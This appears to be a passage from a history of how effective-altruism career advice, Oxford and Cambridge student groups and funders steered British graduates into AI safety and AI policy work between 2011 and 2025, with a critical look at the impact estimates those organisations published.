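Ben Garfinkel met Wiblin at an 80,000 Hours event at Yale, where he was about to graduate in physics, mathematics and philosophy and had no firm plans. He was considering a philosophy master's or more work on quantum cryptography, and was sceptical about AI risk. Over dinner they discussed whether quantum cryptography would benefit society, which seemed unclear. Wiblin later urged him to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and introduced him to the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, which gave him a summer internship. He then studied the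 politics of AI with Allan Dafoe at Yale, while remaining a visiting researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Garfinkel thought he would probably have taken time off to travel and study. But he had already signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and the staff acknowledged that someone else in the movement might have persuaded him later.

In 2016 Zac Kenton was a doctoral student in theoretical physics at Queen Mary University of London and planned to stay in the subject. The online career guide led him to effective altruism and then to AI safety. He too went to work at ASI. An adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, working from the Future of Humanity Institute.

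Some people took much longer. Habiba Islam was an Oxford undergraduate when she went to the first 80,000 Hours talk in 2011. She trained as a barrister and became a consultant at PwC, while giving away everything she earned above £25,000. In 2018 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours each encouraged her to apply to run the administration of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good. She got the job and sorted out their hiring, their finances and an office move.

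These people came from different subjects, but their new employers were closely connected. Members of the movement ran ASI, and the Oxford posts were at organisations whose staff already knew 80,000 Hours well. These ties made introductions easy, but they also make it hard to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of knowing the right people. Among 13 people with ratings of 100 who said what had mattered most, five named the one-to-one advice, four named a conversation with someone in the movement and two named the website.

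### AI policy and headhunting

Staff at 80,000 Hours thought AI policy had an even greater shortage of people than technical research. In 2017 they hired Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, to specialise in AI policy. They hoped an adviser who knew the field could help experienced people, for whom general careers advice was less useful.

Bowerman surveyed 134 people in the movement about what kept them out of AI policy. The most common answer was that they didn't know what jobs there were, followed by a lack of qualifications and of money. He advised 46 people in 2018 and wrote a long guide to the field, but it covered policy careers in the United States. 80,000 Hours had a review of the British civil service, which its advisers used when advising Caleb W, a policy adviser in New Zealand's government who wanted to work on existential risk. They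 also introduced him to people working in Whitehall, but he chose a master's degree at Georgetown University in Washington.

The clearest British result in AI policy came from McIntyre, a general adviser. Cullen, a law student at Harvard, had expected to become a corporate lawyer and donate much of the salary, or to practise environmental or prison law. In 2017 McIntyre suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. By the end of 2018 Cullen was working there part-time but planned to move to OpenAI after graduating.

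80,000 Hours also ran a headhunting service, which started from the employer's needs. A three-week trial in 2017 led to two appointments, and McIntyre began headhunting full time in September 2018. He hired a professional headhunter as an adviser, and he found the Global Priorities Institute a head of research operations. The staff thought headhunting might be more effective than advice, but after about five months' work in total they could point to only one or two plan changes. 80,000 Hours paused the service in January 2021 because, it later explained, the early data favoured advice and the team was running too many programmes for its size (80,000 Hours, 2025).

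*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* counts a hire as an addition to the field only if the recruit would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. 80,000 Hours mostly asked its recruits about the first condition. The second is the question MacAskill had raised about charity jobs in 2011.

80,000 Hours argued that good candidates were scarce. In its surveys, effective altruism organisations said they would give up large donations to keep their latest recruits. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours' staff trusted those answers less, partly because they had given too little thought to how much of senior people's time a new recruit takes up.

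### Checking the claims

The ratings began with people's own accounts, and the staff of 80,000 Hours then judged how much difference their own work had made. For the largest cases, staff usually asked outsiders for an estimate too, but these outsiders tended to be researchers and donors from the same movement. The results also helped to raise money. 80,000 Hours did not publish its 2019 review until it had heard from some of its largest donors, as it had the year before (80,000 Hours, 2020).

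Counting by counterfactual effect causes trouble when several organisations help the same person. In an example from the 2018 appendix, one group spends 49 hours helping a woman called Sally change career, and another spends one. If she needed both, each group can claim the whole change, so together they count it twice. If help from either would have been enough, neither can claim anything. This was a practical problem, because Robinson had dealt with Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours before he reached ASI.

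The best test of the 2018 review came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which had provided half of the money that 80,000 Hours raised in 2017. She contacted some of the people whose career changes the review had rated highest and asked more detailed questions about what they would otherwise have done. Several credited 80,000 Hours with a much smaller role than the review had. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* records her estimate that the review had overstated the organisation's effect on these careers by a factor of two. When the staff applied a stricter standard, five changes that had been rated 100 or more did not meet it.

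80,000 Hours said the most important mistake it found in 2019 was that it had been too ready to believe it had changed the course of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to the effective altruism movement and might have moved with other help. Many of its clients fit that description. Of the 22 people with a new rating of 10 who said in 2018 how they had first heard of 80,000 Hours, eight had heard of it through the movement and another three through Peter Singer.

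If Cotra's correction also holds for changes rated 10, the $16,000 calculated above becomes about $32,000. That is still well below the $100,000 value the staff put on such a change, so the advice could have been worth its cost to donors who shared their priorities. But the $100,000 was a guess, based largely on a survey of about 30 of the movement's leaders.

80,000 Hours replaced its points system with two new ones, including a closer investigation of the few most valuable cases. In its 2020 review, it reported a net gain of 11 top plan changes and another 188 that met broader criteria. It concluded that 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer changes than 2017, despite a larger budget. Its best guess was that the website's rapid growth from 2015 to 2017 had reached a group of people who were ready to change their plans, and that this could happen only once.

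The staff also found that they had led their keenest readers to overestimate how highly 80,000 Hours valued AI careers. In an informal poll in early 2020, active members of the movement thought it valued these careers two to five times as highly, relative to other work on the long-term future, as its staff did. The staff responded by publishing wider lists of problems and careers. They also released a podcast interview in which Garfinkel, whom Wiblin had persuaded to take AI risk seriously, expressed doubts about the movement's focus on it.

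80,000 Hours spent part of this period outside Britain. It finished moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017, and everyone had a visa by April. By the end of 2018 it was planning to return to London, and the staff said the move to California might have been a mistake, since hiring had not been obviously easier there. It probably returned in 2019. The return was a priority for that year, and the mistakes listed that December include the chief executive spending too much of his own time setting up the office. A later job advertisement, 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, shows the team working in London.

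The totals in the reviews are worldwide, with no separate count for Britain. The British evidence comes mostly from the individual histories, which staff chose from their most successful cases and could publish only with the person's permission. These histories show that the advice led some people into AI safety jobs in London and Oxford, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

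## Student groups at Oxford and Cambridge as a recruiting route, 2011 to 2022

Nick Robinson encountered effective altruism as a student at Cambridge and Habiba Islam as a student at Oxford, years before they took the jobs that 80,000 Hours counted among its successes. From 2011, student groups at both universities looked for more people like them. The groups began by asking for donations. Over about ten years, they became places where students could hear about AI risk, decide to work on it and get their first introduction to someone in the field.

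### From malaria nets to AI seminars

Cambridge had a Giving What We Can group by November 2011. Talks.cam, the university's public listing of talks, has only one event in its *Giving What We Can* series, a lecture that month by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen on income, happiness and the low cost of charity. Oxford's groups grew out of the founders' circle and are harder to date, but Oxford had a Giving What We Can chapter and a separate 80,000 Hours group by about 2012.

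The Oxford chapter's organisers wrote up one term's work in their *Oxford Chapter Term Review*, which is undated but probably from late 2013. Every event that term was about giving or poverty. Rob Mather, the founder of the Against Malaria Foundation, drew 65 people. Toby Ord drew 25, which disappointed the organisers: "Considering it's Toby himself, this really should have gone better". More than 40 came to a "giving game", where turning up earned £10 for charity and the audience compared two charities that might receive it. The organisers counted one person who agreed to try regular giving, at least one new member and three new committee members from the whole term. A fundraising drive for malaria nets took about 100 hours of the committee's time and brought in £14,000 before matching, though existing members gave most of the money.

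Cambridge students could hear about AI risk through their groups fairly early because the university had its own research centre on threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In February 2014 the centre held its first public lecture alongside the local Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours groups. Talks.cam's notice, *Existential Risk* (2014), lists the centre's three founders as the speakers: the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, whom Wiblin later consulted for his profile of AI.

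The two student groups merged with a third, Future of Sentience Cambridge, to form EA Cambridge. According to Talks.cam's *EA* series, they held the launch party on Friday 28 April, which makes the year 2017. Giving still mattered to the new group. According to Talks.cam's *Giving 10%* notice, from about the same time, 140 of the just over 3,000 people worldwide who had taken the pledge were Cambridge students.

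By late 2018 Cambridge had a regular seminar on AI safety, called *Engineering Safe AI*. Talks.cam lists 38 sessions, mostly held weekly in term in the engineering department, on how to get AI systems to pursue what people value. The organiser, Adrià Garriga Alonso, gave many of the talks. One session covered "comprehensive AI services", the proposal that advanced AI might arrive as many specialised tools instead of a single powerful agent, so the students heard more than one view of the danger. In February 2019 Jade Leung came from Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI to discuss who should control human-level AI. A series of AI safety meetups followed in January 2020, and in 2021 EA Cambridge was running an AI safety course that later expanded beyond the university.

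Between 2014 and 2020, Cambridge student groups went from occasional lectures on AI to regular activities. The change is harder to date at Oxford, where interested students could go to the Future of Humanity Institute instead of running their own seminar.

### From a first talk to a career adviser

By 2020 many groups relied more on "fellowships" than on evening talks. Fellowships were free discussion courses that usually lasted about eight weeks and required an application. EA Cambridge offered a six-week version. Each week, three to seven students did the reading and then met for an hour and a half with an experienced facilitator. They also got personal mentoring.

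Max Dalton (2020), in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*, reported that 184 people around the world had finished introductory courses that summer and that he expected about 430 more by the end of the year. EA Oxford also ran an in-depth course, which 179 people took in 2020. That was about seven times the size of Ord's audience, and taking a course requires much more commitment than attending a talk. Some of the 179 may have been studying elsewhere, since the pandemic had moved much of the groups' work online.

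Organisers also met members one-on-one. Huw Thomas, who helped lead EA Oxford, wrote a guide to these meetings after the group had been holding them for a year and a half. He thought conversation conveyed the movement's ideas accurately because organisers could add nuance and address doubts as they came up.

Retreats gave the keenest members a few days together to think about their careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried one with about 30 people after its London conference in 2017. Four of them made major changes to their plans, including three who switched from earning to give to direct work. *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) says this far exceeded staff's expectations, but that some of the changes might have happened later anyway.

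After that, groups could refer people to 80,000 Hours. The centre's staff referred 25 group members for coaching in the autumn of 2017, and 15 of them had received it or were due to. By December one was spending a month at the Future of Humanity Institute and another was doing contract work for the centre. The staff would have referred more, but 80,000 Hours had little time for coaching during its annual review.

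Dalton gave an anonymous example of the whole sequence. A student with an outstanding technical degree went to more than 20 group events in a year. A group retreat led to new friends, then to technical workshops and 80,000 Hours coaching, and the student became a researcher at an organisation working on the long-term future. The centre classed this as a strong case of impact. But leading companies in the same field had already offered the student an internship, so the group probably affected the student's choice of career more than their chance of succeeding in it.

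Some organisers were thinking about recruitment from the start. In the 2017 Oxford Prioritisation Project, a team studied how to compare causes and decide where to donate. Before it began, its organiser wrote that one goal was to make the best participants more likely to work for the centre, Open Philanthropy or GiveWell in future.

### Paid organisers

At the start of 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism judged groups mainly by how many people took the Giving What We Can pledge, but by the autumn it was counting referrals to 80,000 Hours. *CEA update, December 2017* (2017) explained that staff now thought the movement lacked talent more than money, as Todd had concluded two years earlier. The Centre gave group leaders internships at its Oxford office and, with EA Cambridge, ran a mentoring scheme in which volunteers supported 35 groups by video call.

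In 2018 the centre began paying people to run groups, full-time or part-time. The figures below are for groups worldwide:

| Year | What the centre provided |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $40,000 for groups |
| 2018 | 22 grant offers worth $623,000, mostly for organisers' time |
| 2019 | Nearly $900,000 in grants |
| 2020 | The equivalent of 20 full-time organisers across 20 groups, in a programme costing $1.32 million |
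| 2022 | Eight weeks of mentoring for 208 university organisers |

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) lists renewed grants that paid for the equivalent of 1.6 full-time posts at EA Oxford and 1.5 at EA Cambridge for a year, plus one for a student careers project that had spun out of the Oxford group. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* records $1,755,921 given to the centre in September 2019 for general support and these grants.

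The centre became more important to the groups that year because two other organisations that had supported them turned to other priorities. In 2020 it hired a full-time Cambridge organiser. It also hired Thomas, whose work at EA Oxford it had funded for two years, to support university groups elsewhere. It decided to focus its own recruitment in 2021 on students.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) said its staff would judge the grants in the first year mainly by counting the group members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. After that, they would count members who went on to work in those areas. They based the list of qualifying roles on 80,000 Hours' priority paths, which included technical AI safety and AI policy, but broadened it somewhat. An organiser's chance of renewed funding therefore depended partly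 on how many students moved towards careers that 80,000 Hours had prioritised.

Dalton's review included a first attempt to measure the results. The centre surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of the larger 2019 grants, and judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. It rated the groups' influence on those 86 as weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. If the ten grants had used the whole $900,000, each moderate or strong case would have cost about $41,000. The figure could well be lower, because fewer people responded than staff had expected and some members might not have changed course until years later. It could also be higher, because the centre was evaluating grants it had made itself.

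### How Open Philanthropy surveyed the people it valued

To find out which of these efforts worked, Open Philanthropy staff Eli Rose and Claire Zabel surveyed about 200 people between September and November 2020. Most worked on the long-term future or were interested in doing so. Many were in AI, and others worked in biosecurity or on building the movement itself.

The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to suggest people whose careers they expected to do unusual amounts of good. As a rough test, the adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being shut out of the field. Ideally, candidates had also risen in the advisers' estimation since mid-2017 and knew the movement well enough not to find the questions strange. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered.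 Each respondent could keep $200 or give it to charity. Rose thought the questionnaire took about three hours.

The survey first asked people to name the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. These could be anything, including a parent or a school. Later it listed 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with the movement and asked how each had affected them. Rose turned the answers into "impact points":

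- 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot";
- the same numbers with a minus sign for the three degrees of "hindered";
- the average, if someone ticked more than one answer. A person who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" gave that influence (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

People could choose "helped a lot" for at most three influences. An influence's score was its share of all the points. Rose also calculated a weighted version, in which he first multiplied each person's points by a number representing how much good Open Philanthropy and its advisers expected that person's career to do. He called these weights highly uncertain guesses.

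### The results for groups

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists seven influences that did well on several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. The ranking of groups depended on how people were asked. Groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the weighted measures when people answered in their own words, but fourth or seventh when people worked through the list of 34. Rose was more suspicious of the prompted answers, because people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead be answering whether they like it. But a list can remind people of things they had forgotten, and he recommended giving the measures about equal weight.

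Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 different ones. The credit went mostly to a few universities, as Rose reported on the EA Forum:

| Groups | Share of all groups' points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

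The often-quoted range of 40% to 55% comes from the last row. Rose charted the leading groups individually, but his text gives only a total for these four, with no separate share for Oxford or Cambridge. Harvard's share covers several groups. The groups at all four universities were older than most, so they had more time to affect people. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some of them said that running it had drawn them in.

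The range is also a share of a fairly small amount. None of the 34 listed influences received more than 10% of the impact points, so the four universities' groups together received at most about 5%. Groups did better in the unprompted answers, but meeting places of all kinds still received only about a tenth of the credit given to organisations, writings, meeting places and named people. Individual people received about 30%, and some of the conversations with them probably began at a group.

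Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, also reported where respondents had studied. Oxford and Cambridge each had 8% of respondents, or about 17 people. His wording, "8% for both Oxford and Cambridge", could mean 8% between them, but his next calculation rules that out. He compared the two with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had 7% of respondents and about 4,500 undergraduates, against about 12,000 at each of the English universities, and concluded that an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey. If Oxford and Cambridge had shared the 8%, an MIT undergraduate would have been nearly five times as likely.

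Roughly one respondent in six had been an undergraduate at Oxford or Cambridge. The MIT figure also suggests that a strong student group was not essential. Rose said that groups at MIT might have had far more effect than they did, yet MIT students were reaching this work at twice the Oxford and Cambridge rate. They may have had the right technical training and found the ideas online or through friends.

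### What the invitations did to the results

An adviser can recommend only people they have heard of. Someone who had been to a student group, an EA Global conference and 80,000 Hours coaching had more chances to meet one of Open Philanthropy's advisers than someone who came to AI safety from a machine learning doctorate and had no contact with the movement. If 100 people work in a field and half came through a student group, but the advisers know 40 of those 50 and only five of the others, almost nine in ten people in a survey of those they know will have come through groups. The 89% response rate doesn't correct this distortion, because it happens before anyone receives an invitation.

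The invitations also affect comparisons between groups. Oxford was home to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the movement's senior figures could more easily notice people there. The weights could add to this effect, since Rose acknowledged that people who had been around longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive.

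Rose acknowledged most of these problems. He wrote that the survey was mainly about success stories and that it missed many people doing valuable work. Some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list of 34. Respondents also gave their names to a funder that many of them might later ask for money. Rose told readers to ignore Open Philanthropy's high ranking for a related reason, but the same caution applies to the organisations it funded. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* lists Zabel, who managed the survey, as one of the British trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was among the seven influences that came out best.

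The survey is still useful for Open Philanthropy's intended purpose. It shows that, among people the movement already knew and valued, university groups often mattered, and that the older groups at famous universities mattered most. It covers 2015 to 2018 best, before most of the paid organisers started. It can't show what fraction of AI safety researchers came through a student group, in Britain or anywhere else.

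### Whether the groups steered their members

An organiser whose salary depends on members entering particular careers has a reason to push them that way. The Centre for Effective Altruism raised this problem when it announced the first grants in 2018. Its staff worried that organisers might press people to apply for jobs that didn't suit them, or direct them to the field where they were most likely to get in instead of the one where they would do the most good. They also worried that organisers would come to see career changes as the most important thing to work on, and would stop questioning the measure even when they had evidence against it.

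A student could reasonably object to the advertising as well as the pressure. EA Cambridge advertised its course as a search for the best ways to improve the world, but the body funding its organisers had already listed the careers that would count. A student who did all the reading, weighed the arguments and decided to become a doctor in Leeds would not have counted towards the group's main measure of success.

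The centre replied that organisers could submit other achievements for credit, such as donations or help for another group. It also required them to represent the movement well, and admitted that these safeguards might be imperfect. Thomas's case for one-to-one meetings is also a partial answer, because students can raise objections in private that they would not raise in a lecture hall. But a private meeting also gives a committed organiser a good opportunity to persuade them. EA Cambridge took steps that help with how members are treated, but much less with what they are taught. It wrote community guidelines, though it said on its *What We Do* page that these were unlikely to be enough to stop everyone from feeling overwhelmed, anxious or unwelcome. It invited anyone affected to contact the organisers, anonymously if they preferred.

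Former members have defended the groups by pointing to members' later careers. *OllieBase's Quick takes* lists what people who were in the University of Warwick's group between about 2014 and 2020 went on to do. They include a research scholar in AI governance, a doctoral student working on AI alignment, a senior biosecurity researcher at Oxford and a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute. The list shows that members went on to work on different problems, and that a group outside Oxford and Cambridge could produce AI safety researchers. But OllieBase, a former member, selected these successes, nearly all of them in fields the movement recommends, and claimed only that the group was possibly part of the reason.

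None of the surveys was designed to find people who had felt steered. The centre's review counted members who acted on the movement's ideas, so it had no category for someone who understood the ideas and disagreed with them. Open Philanthropy's respondents rarely said that an influence had hindered them, but its survey did not include people whom the movement had put off completely.

The same gap affects the evidence on how young recruits should be. Respondents had first heard of these ideas at 20 on average. When Rose asked what age would have been best, the average answer was 16, he reported in a later EA Forum post. Many wished they had known before choosing a degree, and only five would have preferred to hear later than they did. Rose acknowledged that they might be remembering their younger selves as too similar to their present ones, but still took the answers as meaningful evidence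 for reaching out to schools. However, the respondents were people for whom it had worked out well, and a 16-year-old is less able than a university student to argue with an organiser.

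## Policy organisations where graduates started, 2017 to 2023

Students who left Oxford or Cambridge wanting to work on AI policy had very few British employers to choose from. *Policy-oriented government jobs*, an 80,000 Hours guide to the civil service from the Brexit years, suggested only two offices for AI in particular. One was the Government Office for Science, where about 80 people studied new technology in general. The other was the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which one of 80,000 Hours' contacts expected to handle much of the country's future AI policy. Graduates could join the civil service and work their way towards the subject, or try one of a handful of small organisations that depended on grants, often from effective altruism donors.

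### Starting in the civil service

80,000 Hours based its guide on talks with eight serving civil servants and three other people who knew government well. It recommended that most graduates apply to the Treasury's own scheme, or to the generalist or diplomatic branch of the Fast Stream, which trains future senior officials across government. It said people with a master's or doctorate in science, maths or engineering would probably do best in the science and engineering branch. Applying could take up to a year, and most starting salaries were £28,000. The guide advised new recruits to try for a job in a minister's private office, to see how a department worked at the top, and later move to a team dealing with one of the most pressing problems.

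Moving from a graduate scheme to grade 7, a middle-management rank, took about four years. Somebody who started in 2018 could have reached it in 2022, a year before the government set up its AI taskforce. Also in 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note that the government had paused the Fast Stream for 2023.

Staff at 80,000 Hours thought a civil service career would probably do more good than earning to give, for people who suited it and could get influential jobs on the right problems. They divided the government's £802 billion budget by the 145,000 civil servants at graduate-scheme level or above, which gave about £6 million each. They then guessed that a talented official could improve how well budgets were spent by 1% to 10%, which on that average would be worth £60,000 to £600,000 a year. The average is far too high for most posts, because much of the budget goes on pensions, hospitals and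 schools, which a junior official in Whitehall can't redirect. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that many civil servants felt they had little influence. Its better argument was that very few people worked on some important subjects; for example, the Government Office for Science had 80 staff.

Civil servants also have to carry out ministers' decisions, including ones they disagree with, so a graduate who joined because of AI might spend years working on business rates. 80,000 Hours encouraged readers to look for issues that policymakers neglect, such as the long-term future, but told them never to mislead a minister to get their way.

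The guide offered to introduce serving officials to a network of colleagues who wanted their careers to have more impact. The network was probably the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), later renamed Impactful Government Careers. According to the EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers (organization)*, it ran workshops and events, did research and gave civil servants one-to-one careers coaching. It therefore advised people already in government, and the officials who attended its workshops weren't necessarily effective altruists. The *UK Government* page on 80,000 Hours' job board lists ten open government roles, so 80,000 Hours has continued to direct people towards government work.

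### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

One of HIPE's founders, Sophie Dannreuther, later co-founded the best-known British think tank on extreme risks. *Sophie Dannreuther*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), records that she worked across seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, and helped to start HIPE while she was there. Her co-founder at the think tank, Angus Mercer, trained as a lawyer. According to CSER's profile *Angus Mercer*, he helped to manage a London public affairs consultancy before becoming head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also wrote speeches in the secretary of state's office.

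They first called their organisation Alpenglow, which is still its registered name, and later the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). TIME dates its founding to 2020, though other accounts put it a year earlier or later. CLTR advises governments on extreme risks, including those from AI and biology, and puts policymakers in touch with academics who study them. The founders' experience suited this work because few of the Oxford and Cambridge researchers who had been writing about AI risk for years knew how a minister's office worked.

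An early report on these risks had eleven authors, including Mercer, Dannreuther and Toby Ord. Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also contributed, as did Haydn Belfield and Sam Hilton, who ran the secretariat of a parliamentary group. The field was so small that a junior employee at any of these organisations could expect to meet most people in it.

CLTR's income came mainly from a few large donors. According to totals on the EA Forum, the largest up to June 2022 was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Figures after that date come from Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* and Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Alpenglow Group Limited*.

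| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | To June 2022 | Over $2.8 million |
| A private foundation | To June 2022 | Over £1 million |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | To June 2022 | $100,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | Undated | $769,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2024 | £4 million over three years |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $527,000, plus $38,000 |

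Open Philanthropy also promised to match what CLTR raised elsewhere, up to £3 million. Longterm Wiki lists one of Tallinn's earlier gifts as $1,013,000 in 2021, received by the Centre for Effective Altruism for Alpenglow. The site checked the entry and confirmed the recipient but not the amount. If the entry is right, the Oxford charity was handling money for a think tank that was not itself a charity.

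These sums could pay for only a small staff. In 2024 GovAI spent about $200,000, including spending on visiting fellows, for each full-time employee it had at the end of the year. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's £4 million would support about eight people for three years. If CLTR raised enough to claim all the matching money, the total would support about 20.

CLTR also arranged temporary government placements for experts, according to the EA Forum. These helped specialists more than new graduates. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a more typical way in. GovAI takes on researchers for a year at a time, and some of those who left in 2025 went to CLTR. They had already done a year of full-time policy research, so CLTR was probably a second job for many who came to it through effective altruism.

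### The parliamentary group's secretariat

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal club of MPs and peers who share an interest. It has no official powers, and outsiders often do its administrative work. Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded the APPG for Future Generations in the autumn of 2017, according to Hilton's *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (2021). The group's *About the Secretariat* credits CSER with a key part in setting it up.

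Sam Hilton (not the Hilton who rewrote 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk) took over the secretariat with Caroline Baylon, who had worked in defence and foresight. They started with about £30,000. According to CSER's *Sam Hilton*, he founded and ran Effective Altruism London, and in five years as a civil servant he led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy and worked on financial stability at the Treasury. He could therefore offer the group's members knowledge of government as well as the movement's arguments about future people.

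From 2019 Hilton worked about four days a week and Baylon one. In April 2020 they hired Natasha Brian full-time in a junior post. The post was an unusual first job because a junior employee could work directly with members of both Houses. She and Hilton wrote up the group's results in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (2021). By August 2020, after roughly one person-year of work, the secretariat had supported Lord Bird's Well-being of Future Generations Bill, started an inquiry into long-term policymaking and signed up 75 parliamentarians. Hilton also credits it with pushing Parliament to set up a select committee on risk, though he was describing his own work and other people had wanted such a committee too.

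The APPG for Future Generations lists the Centre for Effective Altruism among its funders in its *APPG on Future Generations impact report*. By June 2022 it had also received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. This funding was never enough to create a steady supply of jobs. Hilton failed to raise the money to expand and cut his hours to one day a week in early 2021. Brian left in March 2022. Baylon then ran the secretariat, but she had to stop in early 2024 and there was no money for a replacement, so the group lost its registration that March. It was running events again by November 2025.

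### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI offered something much closer to a graduate scheme. It grew out of a research group that started at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program, which started in 2017 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI left Oxford University in 2021. For the next three years it was legally part of Effective Ventures, the charity that also housed 80,000 Hours, and the charity's trustees had formal authority over it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that it became fully independent in 2024. Ben Garfinkel, who had come to Oxford after meeting Robert Wiblin, was by then its director.

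Its main programme for newcomers is a three-month paid fellowship. Fellows choose a research project, work on it with a supervisor, attend seminars and meet people who might employ them. GovAI also takes about 15 Research Scholars a year for one-year posts, and it has lent some of them to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry now responsible for AI. The two annual reports give these figures, from which the number of fellows in 2023 can be worked out:

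| Year | Full-time staff at year end | Spending | Fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 20 | | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.07 million | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million | 81 | 18,000 |

The director's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows instead of 81. On either figure, getting in had become much harder. About one in 28 applicants won a place in 2023, compared with roughly one in 270 in 2024 and one in 220 or more in 2025. GovAI wrote that applications had risen more than a hundredfold in the three years to 2024, so there can't have been many more than 100 at the start. The newer applicants also included more people in mid or late career. A graduate with a good degree and some reading in AI policy had a much better chance before 2023 than afterwards.

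About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. If that rate held for the 36 fellows of 2024, about 22 of them got such jobs, spread across several countries. Fellows from that year went to the British technology ministry, the European Union's AI Office, the American Department of Commerce, think tanks and Google DeepMind. Some of the 2025 fellows joined the AI Security Institute.

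The 60% figure may overstate the fellowship's effect, because GovAI has more than 200 applicants for each place and picks people who already look likely to succeed. In its 2024 survey, the average former fellow thought the programme had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by half. These are fellows' own guesses about what would otherwise have happened, and Ajeya Cotra had found guesses of this kind too generous when she checked 80,000 Hours' results. Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place would be a much better test.

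The work could lead to a job in government. Anderljung was a senior consultant at the accountancy firm EY in Sweden and then GovAI's deputy director before going on secondment to the Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. He returned to GovAI and now directs its policy work and research. Leung stayed in government longer, and by November 2025 she was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer.

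GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025, partly to be nearer policymakers. Six more staff were due to start in January 2026. For 2026, GovAI planned about 100 fellowships across London and Washington, and 18 to 20 Research Scholars. It also planned a trial track for people in jobs such as communications and operations, because employers were also asking for people who were not researchers.

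### Donors abroad and British policy

Much of the money behind these jobs came from outside Britain. Tallinn is Estonian, while Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute are American. Critics suspect that such donors have bought influence over policy. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argues that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. In Britain, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) alleged cronyism over that year's AI summit. One of its targets was an aide to Rishi Sunak whose link to the industry was through business rather than grants to think tanks. He was on leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that had taken money from two of DeepMind's founders.

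A critic of CLTR and GovAI could argue that foreign donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay for the experts whom British officials consult, while people worried about other harms from AI can't afford the same presence. The organisations' own documents support part of this. GovAI has had staff on secondment in the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, and in October 2024 it held a workshop with CLTR on the government's planned AI bill. The minister for AI spoke at GovAI's London office a year later. Good Ventures' *GovAI* describes a $2.8 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2025, partly to develop a "talent pipeline". The donors therefore paid to train people for policy jobs and to give them contact with government. The grant records and annual reports contain no evidence that the donors chose who went into a department or what those people recommended.

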